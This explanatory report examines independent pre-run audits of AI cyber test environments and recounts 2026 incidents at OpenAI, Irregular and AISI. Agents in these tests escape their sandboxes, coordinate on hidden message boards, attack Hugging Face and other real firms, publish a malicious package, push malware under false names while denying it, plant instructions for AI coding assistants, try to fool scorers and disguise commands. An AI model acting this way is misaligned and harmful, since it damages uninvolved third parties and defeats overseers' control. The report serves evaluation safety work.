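# Independent audits of AI test environments before models are run in them

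## What is an AI test environment, and what would it mean to audit one before use?

An AI test environment, or evaluation environment, is the set of machines, network, tools and task files that developers and outside testers use to test an AI model. Current models can work as agents, running commands and installing software over hundreds of steps to reach a goal, so testers have to give them a computer to work on. When testing a dangerous skill, such as breaking into networks, testers normally put that computer inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it.

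A pre-run audit would check a test environment, and the services and staff procedures around it, before anyone starts the model. The idea became urgent in summer 2026, when models being tested by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted on real systems outside their environments. Some broke through their isolation. Others used internet access that testers had opened on purpose or left open by mistake, according to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

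### One test from set-up to score

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag tasks. The model gets a fictional scenario and is told that a secret piece of data, the flag, is on another machine in the network. It has to break in and retrieve the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the model doesn't have to use a particular method.

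*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks of this kind, built from real security flaws in 53 open-source projects. Each task gives the agent two compiled versions of a program, an older one with the flaw and a newer one with the fix. The agent must work out the flaw, mainly by comparing the two versions, and then attack a running copy of the older one.

Testers first have to specify what the environment contains. AISI's *Evaluation Configuration* describes the two files used for this in Inspect Cyber, an extension of AISI's open-source testing framework Inspect. One file holds the prompt, the files to copy onto each machine and the correct flag. The other lists the machines and their connections. The simplest example has an agent's machine and a victim machine. CyberBinGym, which also runs on Inspect, is more elaborate. One container (an isolated part of a computer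 that works like a separate machine) holds modern tools for reading compiled code. Another holds the operating system that the old program needs, in some cases one from 2016. The victim container runs the flawed program and protects a newly generated flag, and a proxy, or gateway, handles all traffic to the outside. Wijayadi and colleagues also remove anything that would reveal the answer, such as source code, crash reports and build logs.

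The harness is the software that gives the model its task and tools and records what it does. A language model only produces text, so the harness takes each command the model writes, runs it in the sandbox, returns the output and asks for the next step. A harness can be very short. AISI's guide to Inspect has an example with a one-line prompt, a command line, a to-do list, a container and three attempts at an answer. Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in, which limits what the agent can touch, although AISI concedes in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that an agent might in future attack the harness from inside the sandbox. David and Gervais (2026) divide *CrackMeBench* in a similar way. Their harness calls the model from the host computer, runs the agent's commands in a container with no network, and keeps the answer key and the model's credentials out of that container.

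CyberBinGym allows some outbound access (connections from inside the environment to outside systems), but only through the proxy. Agents can use it to reach the AI models' interfaces, the public registry of Python software (PyPI), and the official Ubuntu and Debian software repositories, but web search is off.

Audits are more complicated at a large laboratory, where many test runs depend on the same services. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the July incident, every run had its own container, but many containers drew software packages from a shared internal store, Artifactory, often with the same credential. Some workloads could also read web content through a central cache, and the rules were stricter for some workloads than for others. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that Artifactory itself could reach the internet to fetch packages.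 An inspector who examined one container would have correctly found no direct internet connection but missed a possible way out through the store. A useful audit therefore has to cover the evaluation infrastructure, which includes the environment and its shared services, credentials, monitoring and staff procedures.

When the agent submits a flag, a scorer compares it with the real one. If they match, Wijayadi and colleagues read the record of the run by hand and refuse credit if the agent got the flag by tampering with the environment or by using a command feature that the target program already had. A separate scorer checks whether the agent found the flaw by feeding the agent's input to both versions of the program and confirming that only the older one fails in the expected way. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6, found the flaw in 88 of the 100 tasks and earned credit for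 the flag in 20. It averaged about two hours and $28 per task.

The record makes this scoring possible, but stopping a run that is going wrong requires a person or program to watch the logs while the agent works. Anthropic lists such real-time monitoring among the measures that would have helped expose its own problem sooner.

### Why testers switch off the misuse filters

Companies surround their released models with misuse filters, which look for dangerous requests or answers and block them. Testers usually switch these filters off when measuring a model's cyber skills, because a model that a filter stops halfway gets the same score as one that cannot do the task. Anthropic calls the practice standard, and AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes "deliberately permissive conditions". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) counts refusals among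 the things that can make a capability score misleadingly low. Developers use the score to decide how strong the released product's safeguards must be, so an underestimate could leave the public with too little protection.

A model with reduced safeguards may still show some restraint. The models in Anthropic's tests had been through their normal safety training, but they ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany a release. Training is a weak barrier here because the model has been instructed to attack, and it has little reason to hold back if it believes everything it can reach is part of the exercise.

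When a model is tested without safeguards, safety depends mostly on the test environment. Anthropic writes that such testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The environment must also withstand a model whose abilities nobody knows yet, because the test is meant to discover them.

AISI's sandboxing protocol grades isolation separately for tools (what the model may use), host (how well the sandbox keeps the model from taking over the underlying computer) and network (which other systems the model can contact). An environment can do well on one and badly on another. AISI's *Cybench*, the documentation for a suite of capture-the-flag tasks, describes a container with unrestricted network access. The user has to set a variable acknowledging the risks before it will run, but this establishes only that the user has seen a warning.

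### What an audit would be an audit of

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies and distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Evaluation is any activity that "measures, characterizes, or analyzes properties of AI models or systems", or of the organisations that operate them. An audit is a "systematic, evidence-based process" in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It aims to assure others that the organisation's information is accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. The frontier AI audits the paper proposes are narrower, because the auditor must be a third party with deep access to non-public information.

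If an operator states that an environment has no internet access, verification would mean testing the possible routes to the internet to see whether the statement is true. Evaluation would mean measuring how hard it is for an agent to break out of the container, and AISI already runs tests in which agents deliberately try to escape. An audit could use both, and should give its readers a conclusion and the evidence behind it. The hand reading of run records in CyberBinGym is also called a "trajectory audit", but the benchmark's makers do it themselves, after the run, to determine the score.

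An environment audit checks whether the place where the model runs is closed where the operator believes it is, and whether the tasks in it work. An audit of the model covers what it can do and how it tends to behave, while an audit of the company's safety practices covers how the company makes decisions, protects its secrets and responds to trouble. A good result in one audit does not guarantee a good result in the others. A model with sound safety training can attack a real company if its operator has wrongly told it that it is in a simulation, and a careful laboratory can rent a faulty environment from a supplier.

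Brundage and colleagues would rather audit the company as a whole. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, hardware and governance, and they warn of "abstraction error", which means examining one component and drawing conclusions about the entire organisation. The warning applies to environment audits, because a sealed network doesn't show that staff will act on an alarm. It is also a reason to do them, because a company-wide audit that didn't cover a test's network settings could easily miss an open connection.

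### Who checks, and when

The international guideline ISO 19011, as quoted by the American National Standards Institute, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging it against set criteria. Auditors in other industries classify audits by the relationship between the auditor and the organisation being audited. In the draft revision of the guideline from ISO (2025), an organisation's internal audits are first-party and its audits of outside suppliers are second-party. The American Society for Quality names the auditing body's independence as a key component of third-party audits.

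A first-party check of a test environment is one that the operator makes of its own set-up. A laboratory that inspects an environment it has hired from a testing firm makes a second-party check, and a body independent of both would make a third-party one. These labels are easy to misapply because the companies already use "third party" for outsiders who test their models. Irregular, a security firm that runs evaluations for Anthropic and OpenAI, is a third party when it reports on a laboratory's model, but any check it makes of its own test environment is first-party. The same is true of AISI, which builds its own cyber ranges (simulated networks for security exercises). Outside testing of a model therefore does not by itself mean that an outsider has checked the environment.

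Unlike an investigation, a pre-run audit takes place before anything has gone wrong. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI worked with METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and with the research organisation Redwood Research on the behaviour of its models. Anthropic signed an initial eight-week agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff. Investigators like these know that something went wrong and have a record to work from. A pre-run auditor has only the configuration, the people who run it and whatever tests the auditor thinks to try, but can look for problems before they cause an incident. Anthropic concluded that "careful validation of all internet access paths before evaluations began" would have helped to surface its problem.

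An early check can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues note that AI systems change constantly and that an accurate finding may mislead within days or weeks. In a test environment, a new software package or a changed network rule could have that effect. Engineers call such changes configuration drift.

### Containment and validity

An environment audit checks that the test will harm nothing outside the environment (containment) and that the result will measure what it is meant to measure (validity).

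Errors of validity get less attention after an incident, but they can be large. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking (exploiting shortcuts instead of doing the work), and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI, which recounts the case, also lists contamination (the model has seen the answers or can look them up), broken tasks, and sandbagging (the model underperforms on purpose). An inspector could find a missing file, an unreliable service or an answer key left where the agent can read it, but inspecting the machines won't show in advance that a model is going to sandbag.

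According to the change log of AISI's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, another capture-the-flag suite, the scorer has since February 2026 marked a run as incorrect, with an explanation, when it cannot read the flag from the sandbox. A fault in the test environment can therefore be counted as a model failure unless someone reads the explanations. Testers check for some problems themselves before a run. AISI encourages verifying that tasks are solvable, and Wijayadi and colleagues discarded program pairs that failed their checks, then chose their 100 tasks from the remaining 604.

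The same repair often improves both containment and validity. An open internet connection lets an agent attack third parties and look up the answers. An unsolvable task distorts the score, and OpenAI found that agents stuck on seemingly impossible tasks turned to riskier methods.

Safety and realism sometimes conflict. According to OpenAI, AISI enabled live internet access in its cyber ranges so that agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. Closing the connection would have made the test safer but less realistic. An auditor can establish that a connection exists, where it leads and whether the operator knows about it. The operator should decide whether the added realism justifies the risk before the audit begins, because otherwise the auditor has no agreed boundary to check the environment against.

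## What went wrong in AI test environments in 2026?

Between January and July 2026, models being tested in environments run by OpenAI, the testing firm Irregular, and AISI acted on real outside systems. Most of the evidence comes from the operators' own reports, although METR and Redwood Research read OpenAI's records of the worst week.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the tasks with misuse filters off, using GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. It intended each agent to work alone and offline, getting any software packages it needed from Artifactory, the shared internal store.

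In practice, the store connected the agents to one another as well as to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that Artifactory doesn't keep users' activity separate, so an agent installing a package could notice other agents doing the same. The store also had undiscovered security flaws.

The first signs of trouble came in the spring, mostly in training runs, which shared this infrastructure with the evaluations. According to OpenAI, on May 8 an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26 some agents had reached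 the internet through Artifactory, and at about the same time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden connections.

On May 26, during unrelated research work, agents searched OpenAI's central web cache and found six Hugging Face access keys that users had left exposed online. Without permission, they used the keys to create a repository and run a small relay program on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

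On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

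The agents kept their access for another week, until their heavy use made Artifactory unavailable late on July 4. Responders then found an administrator account the agents had created, took the store offline and rebuilt it. They also withdrew the shared credential from new research workloads and blocked the known weak points. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, and just after midnight UTC an agent reached an outside website again.

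Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. The June 27 alert is the most serious because staff knew which evaluation was responsible and what the agents were doing with the store, yet let it continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's importance at the time. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

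#### The July attack

By the evening of July 8, the agents had a new message board, this time writing their messages into folder names. METR and Redwood Research estimate that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it by July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most never took part. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. The counts are approximate because the data missed a small part of the activity and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents.

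The agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. They entered Hugging Face by combining flaws in its software with login keys that its users had left exposed online. On July 11 an agent ran its first command on one of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process datasets for users. In less than 13 hours the agents went from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

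OpenAI writes that the agents carried out the attack to cheat by finding the solutions online, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags for their tasks, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. They then spent much of their effort trying to fool this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check, and the calculated flags would have passed.

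Both investigations found that broken tasks played a large part. According to OpenAI, 198 of the ExploitGym tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Unsolved tasks aren't necessarily impossible, but METR found that the agents that first looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task, in which the named flaw could not produce a working attack. ExploitGym was not meant to include impossible tasks, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable.

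#### Discovery and damage

Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on July 13 and later counted about 17,600 actions they had taken. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

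OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face break-in only after its agents had attacked its own systems. On July 19, agents took control of a group of OpenAI's servers and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. A monitoring alert that day led responders to stop the ExploitGym runs. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

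The agents obtained production credentials and limited internal data from Hugging Face, and copied four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository, but the change never reached a released product. Along the way, they broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and stored files in someone's account at an unnamed storage service. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. It had to rebuild the server group that the agents had taken over, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model.

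OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The combination looks less rare in OpenAI's own timeline, which shows that an agent with an impossible task had tried to break through Artifactory on May 8 and that agents were passing notes within the week. Training had also encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI found that models sometimes earned a reward after probing infrastructure outside their task, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

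OpenAI has since introduced monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which none of the evaluations had. The company estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The alert would have helped only if the team had then stopped the run, which the on-call staff had not done in June.

The records may also not be fully reliable. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see.

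### Irregular's test environments

Irregular builds simulated company networks and tests models in them for large AI laboratories. It runs thousands of simulations or more before a model release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed incidents in Irregular's environments.

In the exercises that went wrong, Anthropic told its Claude models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the environments were connected to the open internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and writes that neither company knew about the connection. The prompts also did not limit where the models could look for the flag.

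Anthropic has found four incidents in these environments across seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. The models were all working alone on capture-the-flag tasks.

#### The four Anthropic incidents

Four of the seven runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After failing against the simulated target, it found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic considers this the most serious damage of the four incidents. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model also downloaded all the users' email addresses and deleted an account. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real and continued attacking it.

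Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its exercise with instructions for a fictional company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the real public registry, and wait for the simulated company to install it. To register, it needed an email address, and it spent hundreds of steps looking for a phone number, and briefly for money to pay for one, before it found a free email provider. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to get into that company's live database.

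The test environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours, while an internal research model was partway through an exercise. The model looked for the machine elsewhere, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into a real company's application. It eventually recognised that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic at first took this as a sign that newer models might respond better, but its later experiments weakened that interpretation. When researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised the company, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays.

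The oldest incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried to abort seven more times. Between attempts, it found a third party's machine, used a password stored there to gain administrator access, changed settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model reached its limit on tokens, the units of text it processes.

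Anthropic attributes all four incidents to a misconfiguration, but the models reached the internet by three different routes. Opus 4.7's container had a direct connection. Mythos 5 used credentials it found inside the exercise. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 connected through the machines they had been told to attack. A test of only the container's own connection could have missed the last two routes.

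#### How Anthropic found them

Anthropic began reviewing its runs on July 23 because of OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two organisations it could reach by then had not noticed the intrusions.

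This search missed the January break-in because the AI agent Anthropic relied on to find the relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. The break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months when staff came across these runs in August while preparing transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

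#### Anthropic's change of mind

In July Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to a failure of the harness and operations than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers want. The models had called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in its later alignment assessment, where it found that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly.

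The best evidence concerns Mythos 5. Researchers took the outputs the model had seen during its run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in about 1% of its steps. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility but did not significantly change its actions. It abandoned its plan to upload the package only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

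Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated. Its experiments suggest that clearer instructions would also have helped. When researchers gave the internal research model an approved way to abandon a broken task, it used it in every replay, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A note forbidding access to the real company stopped Opus 4.7 every time. These experiments were replays in which another model supplied outside systems' responses, so the effect might be smaller in a live test.

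#### OpenAI, Meta and Irregular's account

Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 about a similar case. OpenAI had told its models that they could not reach the internet, but a misconfiguration let them do so. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website through what appeared to be a basic security weakness. It then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular identified no effects beyond the site's own data.

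On August 5, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had gained internet access and hacked an outside organisation, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model also changed the organisation's internal systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson said that it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed and that there was no sandbox escape (quoted in The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026).

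Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the firm's own explanation, concentrating on the scenario in which the model helps a malicious employee reach a company's production database. Irregular's engineers had invented the company's name, which turned out to match a real domain. The firm normally checks that such names do not belong to anyone, but the domain was little known and the initial review missed it. The instructions gave the models the simulated target's internal addresses, and in most runs the models kept to those. A few targeted the real domain, which they could reach because internet access was on.

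Irregular argues that the incidents were hard to detect because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring tools are little help because a model in a hacking test is supposed to behave like an attacker, so the tools also flag most of its legitimate actions. These difficulties are real, but even at that rate, a firm that runs thousands of simulations before each release should expect such an incident from time to time.

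Security experts criticised Irregular's postmortem in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular gave no total number of incidents and argued that the public disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He also noted that the post gives three different explanations for the matching name: a human mistake, an obscure domain that a check could easily miss, and a domain that someone might register after the test is built. Irregular's proposal to recheck its environments continuously would directly address only the last of these. Woodward added that the post contains no dates and nothing that an outsider could test.

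Anthropic's findings support the criticism. Anthropic writes that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and the January incident came from another exercise. The claim of a single scenario therefore fits the OpenAI case and the Opus 4.7 runs, but not all the incidents in Irregular's environments. The Record is too harsh in reporting that Irregular did not say whether anyone had notified the affected third parties, because Irregular's post states that they had been informed.

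It is still unclear why the connection was open. Irregular writes that it provided internet access unintentionally, but also that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access. Anthropic refers to both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding. A technician might have left a control off by accident, or Irregular might have designed an environment with some access while its customer assumed there was none. In these accounts, neither company says which setting was wrong or who was responsible for checking it.

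### AISI's cyber ranges

In late July, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It ran the agents in virtual machines, software-based computers that kept them away from its other systems, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had given the agents internet access to make the test more realistic, and did not foresee that they would use it against real people.

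The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. AISI intended them to stay inside the simulated range. According to OpenAI, the prompt specified which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not, but it did not explain what the agents could and could not do on the internet.

UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, a rate of one run in 35. The difference is hard to interpret because many of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents used what it had left behind.

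That agent spent more than a day trying to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Willison (2026), quoting AISI's technical report, reports that the agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a project it apparently took to be part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing the code and created a second account to vouch for the change. It also emailed the project's maintainers under false names and hid instructions in a bug report for any AI coding assistant that might read it. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it.

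A human maintainer refused the change. Someone else had been suspicious of the code and had run it in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly accessed. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges that some actions had limited effects and that several of the attempts narrowly failed because people were careful, not because a technical barrier stopped them.

GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were smaller. OpenAI reports that the model reused a GitHub access key that another laboratory's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside network services. It also made a server inside its test environment reachable from the internet, with attack code on it. This setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

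The reuse of the key resembles what happened at OpenAI, where separate agents found each other through Artifactory. At AISI, the shared place was GitHub, where one agent had publicly offered to work with others on the same challenge and left instructions for using its accounts.

The agent's behaviour began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on the morning of July 28, when it received an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation itself as it ran. Staff started reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and ended all the runs within an hour.

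AISI partly attributes the agents' out-of-bounds behavior to a faulty prompt, which in a number of runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the prompt cannot be the whole cause. AISI also admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved.

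Willison, a software developer, was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing. AISI stresses that no agent tried to escape its sandbox. Both points are correct. The virtual machines protected AISI's own systems from the agents, but they did not protect anyone on the internet.

### The causes compared

The table sorts the causes into five kinds. An open path is a connection that the operator thinks is closed. A breakable boundary is a barrier that works until a model attacks it. Permissive design is freedom that the operator knowingly gave the model. A faulty task has a mistake in its design or set-up. Weak monitoring includes failing to act on an alert.

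Some incidents had several causes, and the operators disagree about how much each one mattered. Faulty tasks and weak monitoring appear in all three columns. Faulty tasks often gave models a reason to look for a way onto the internet, although the tasks themselves didn't provide one.

| Cause | OpenAI's own environment | Irregular's environments | AISI's cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open path | Not the cause of the July attack: the containers had no direct connection | Live internet access that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not expect | Not a cause: AISI knew about the connection |
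| Breakable boundary | Unknown flaws in Artifactory, which agents exploited to get out | Not a cause: the models used open routes | Not a cause: no agent tried to escape the sandbox |
| Permissive design | Misuse filters off; many containers shared one package store and credential | Misuse filters off; Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to search | Misuse filters off; open internet access with no explicit rules for its use |
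| Faulty task | 198 tasks that no model has solved, some of them probably impossible | A fictional name that matched a real domain; a target that shut down after 24 hours; an abort command that did not work | Prompts that made some runs seem impossible to solve within the rules |
| Weak monitoring | Staff let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert | Nobody noticed the intrusions during the runs; the January case stayed hidden until August | No live monitoring of the evaluation; a general security alert came after three days |

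## Why might an outside auditor be needed?

The operators could have found several of these faults themselves by testing every network route or trying to solve their own tasks before a run. Anyone who wants an outside auditor therefore has to explain why more careful checking by the operators would not be enough.

### Who has asked for what

Few people have asked for an independent check of the test environment before each run. Most published responses to the incidents propose either a check before each run by the operator or independent oversight of something other than the test environment.

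In its August guidance for outside testers who run unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic recommends a sandbox with no internet access by default and says that "This configuration should be verified before every evaluation begins." It tells the testers to probe the sandbox themselves and doesn't mention an outside checker. Irregular wants a "more systematic process for reviewing and revalidating evaluations before each run", mainly to catch fictional names that have come to match real domains, but doesn't say who should carry it out. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees scope, isolation and internet access with outside testers, which could lead to clearer agreements but not necessarily to an inspection.

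The calls for independent audits concern AI safety more broadly than test environments. In January 2026, before any of the incidents was public, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for external audits of frontier AI, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage complained that AI companies "kind of write their own rules", a remark repeated in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. After the incidents, Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, asked for outside experts to evaluate "whether companies' safety frameworks actually keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds". A safety framework is a company's written policy for handling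 such risks, so an expert could review one thoroughly without examining a test network.

Other proposals concern a different stage of the work. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, argued in July that third-party assessments of training runs "should become a standard part" of frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which outsiders examine how a developer carried out its own tests. The outsiders could ask about the environment, but only after the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigations of the most serious incidents. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* puts "better monitoring and shutdown mechanisms" first.

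The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has a section on "secure evaluation infrastructure". The term refers to systems that let auditors examine a model without exposing the developer's secrets, not to checks that a sandbox is closed.

An independent audit before a run would combine the timing Anthropic proposes with the independence Freedman and Hadfield call for, but neither suggests doing both. The four arguments for such an audit have to be pieced together from what they and others have written about the incidents.

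### Fast tests and harmed strangers

1. An operator gains by testing quickly.
2. When a model gets out, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the test.
3. An operator that keeps the gain and bears only some of the harm will check less than those people would want.
4. Therefore, someone who gains nothing from speed should check the environment.

Anthropic's experience with its training environments, in which models learn by trial and error, supports the first premise. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than its systems could vet them, and its human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings as false alarms. But operators can evidently slow down without an outsider forcing them to, since in April the company froze changes to the environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and misconfiguration,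 and reinstated those only after fixing them.

Operators also bear some of the harm. OpenAI had to rebuild servers, and Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). But an operator's reputation suffers only if someone traces the attack to the operator. "There are victims of these models we might not know about," Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne warns in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

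An audit could do harm by causing delay. Irregular usually has two or three days for its tests before a model release, so a week-long audit would not fit. A laboratory might respond by running fewer tests and then release the model knowing less about its dangers.

However, auditors could do much of the work earlier. An auditor could spend a week on the design of an environment that will host thousands of runs, leaving only a short recheck before each batch. Anthropic similarly advises partners to carry out lengthy escape tests before they begin any evaluations. Incidents also cause delays. Anthropic had to add new safeguards before it resumed its cyber evaluations.

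The argument supports the claim that operators have weak incentives better than the claim that inspection is the remedy. Making operators compensate the strangers they harm would also strengthen their incentives, though only for harms that someone discovers.

### Each company relying on the other

1. When a laboratory hires a testing firm, either company can check the firm's environment.
2. Each can assume that the other has done so.
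3. If both assume this, nobody checks.
4. Therefore, a body separate from both should have an explicit duty to check.

Anthropic blames a misunderstanding for the open connection at Irregular. This may be an example of one company leaving a check to another, though neither company says it did so. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting and agreeing on each exercise's set-up and assumptions.

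The premises also establish only that someone should have the duty, and a contract could give it to either company instead of an outside auditor. Anthropic is already "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone" and promises more rigorous assurance work with its suppliers, which would amount to a second-party check. The check need not be difficult. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". Adding an auditor could make matters worse if both companies took less care because they expected the auditor to find any problem.

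An employee of either company could audit the environment, but an outsider is less likely to start from the beliefs the companies share. Anthropic was so sure the environment was sealed that it told its models so. An outside auditor could have asked each company separately to write down what the environment could reach, then tested the answers on the machines. This would have exposed the mistake whether the companies disagreed or were both wrong.

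### One supplier, several laboratories

1. Laboratories share testing firms and testing software.
2. A fault in something they share can affect all of them.
3. Each laboratory sees only its own runs.
4. Therefore, an outside check of the shared environment would protect them all, and could find faults that a single customer would miss.

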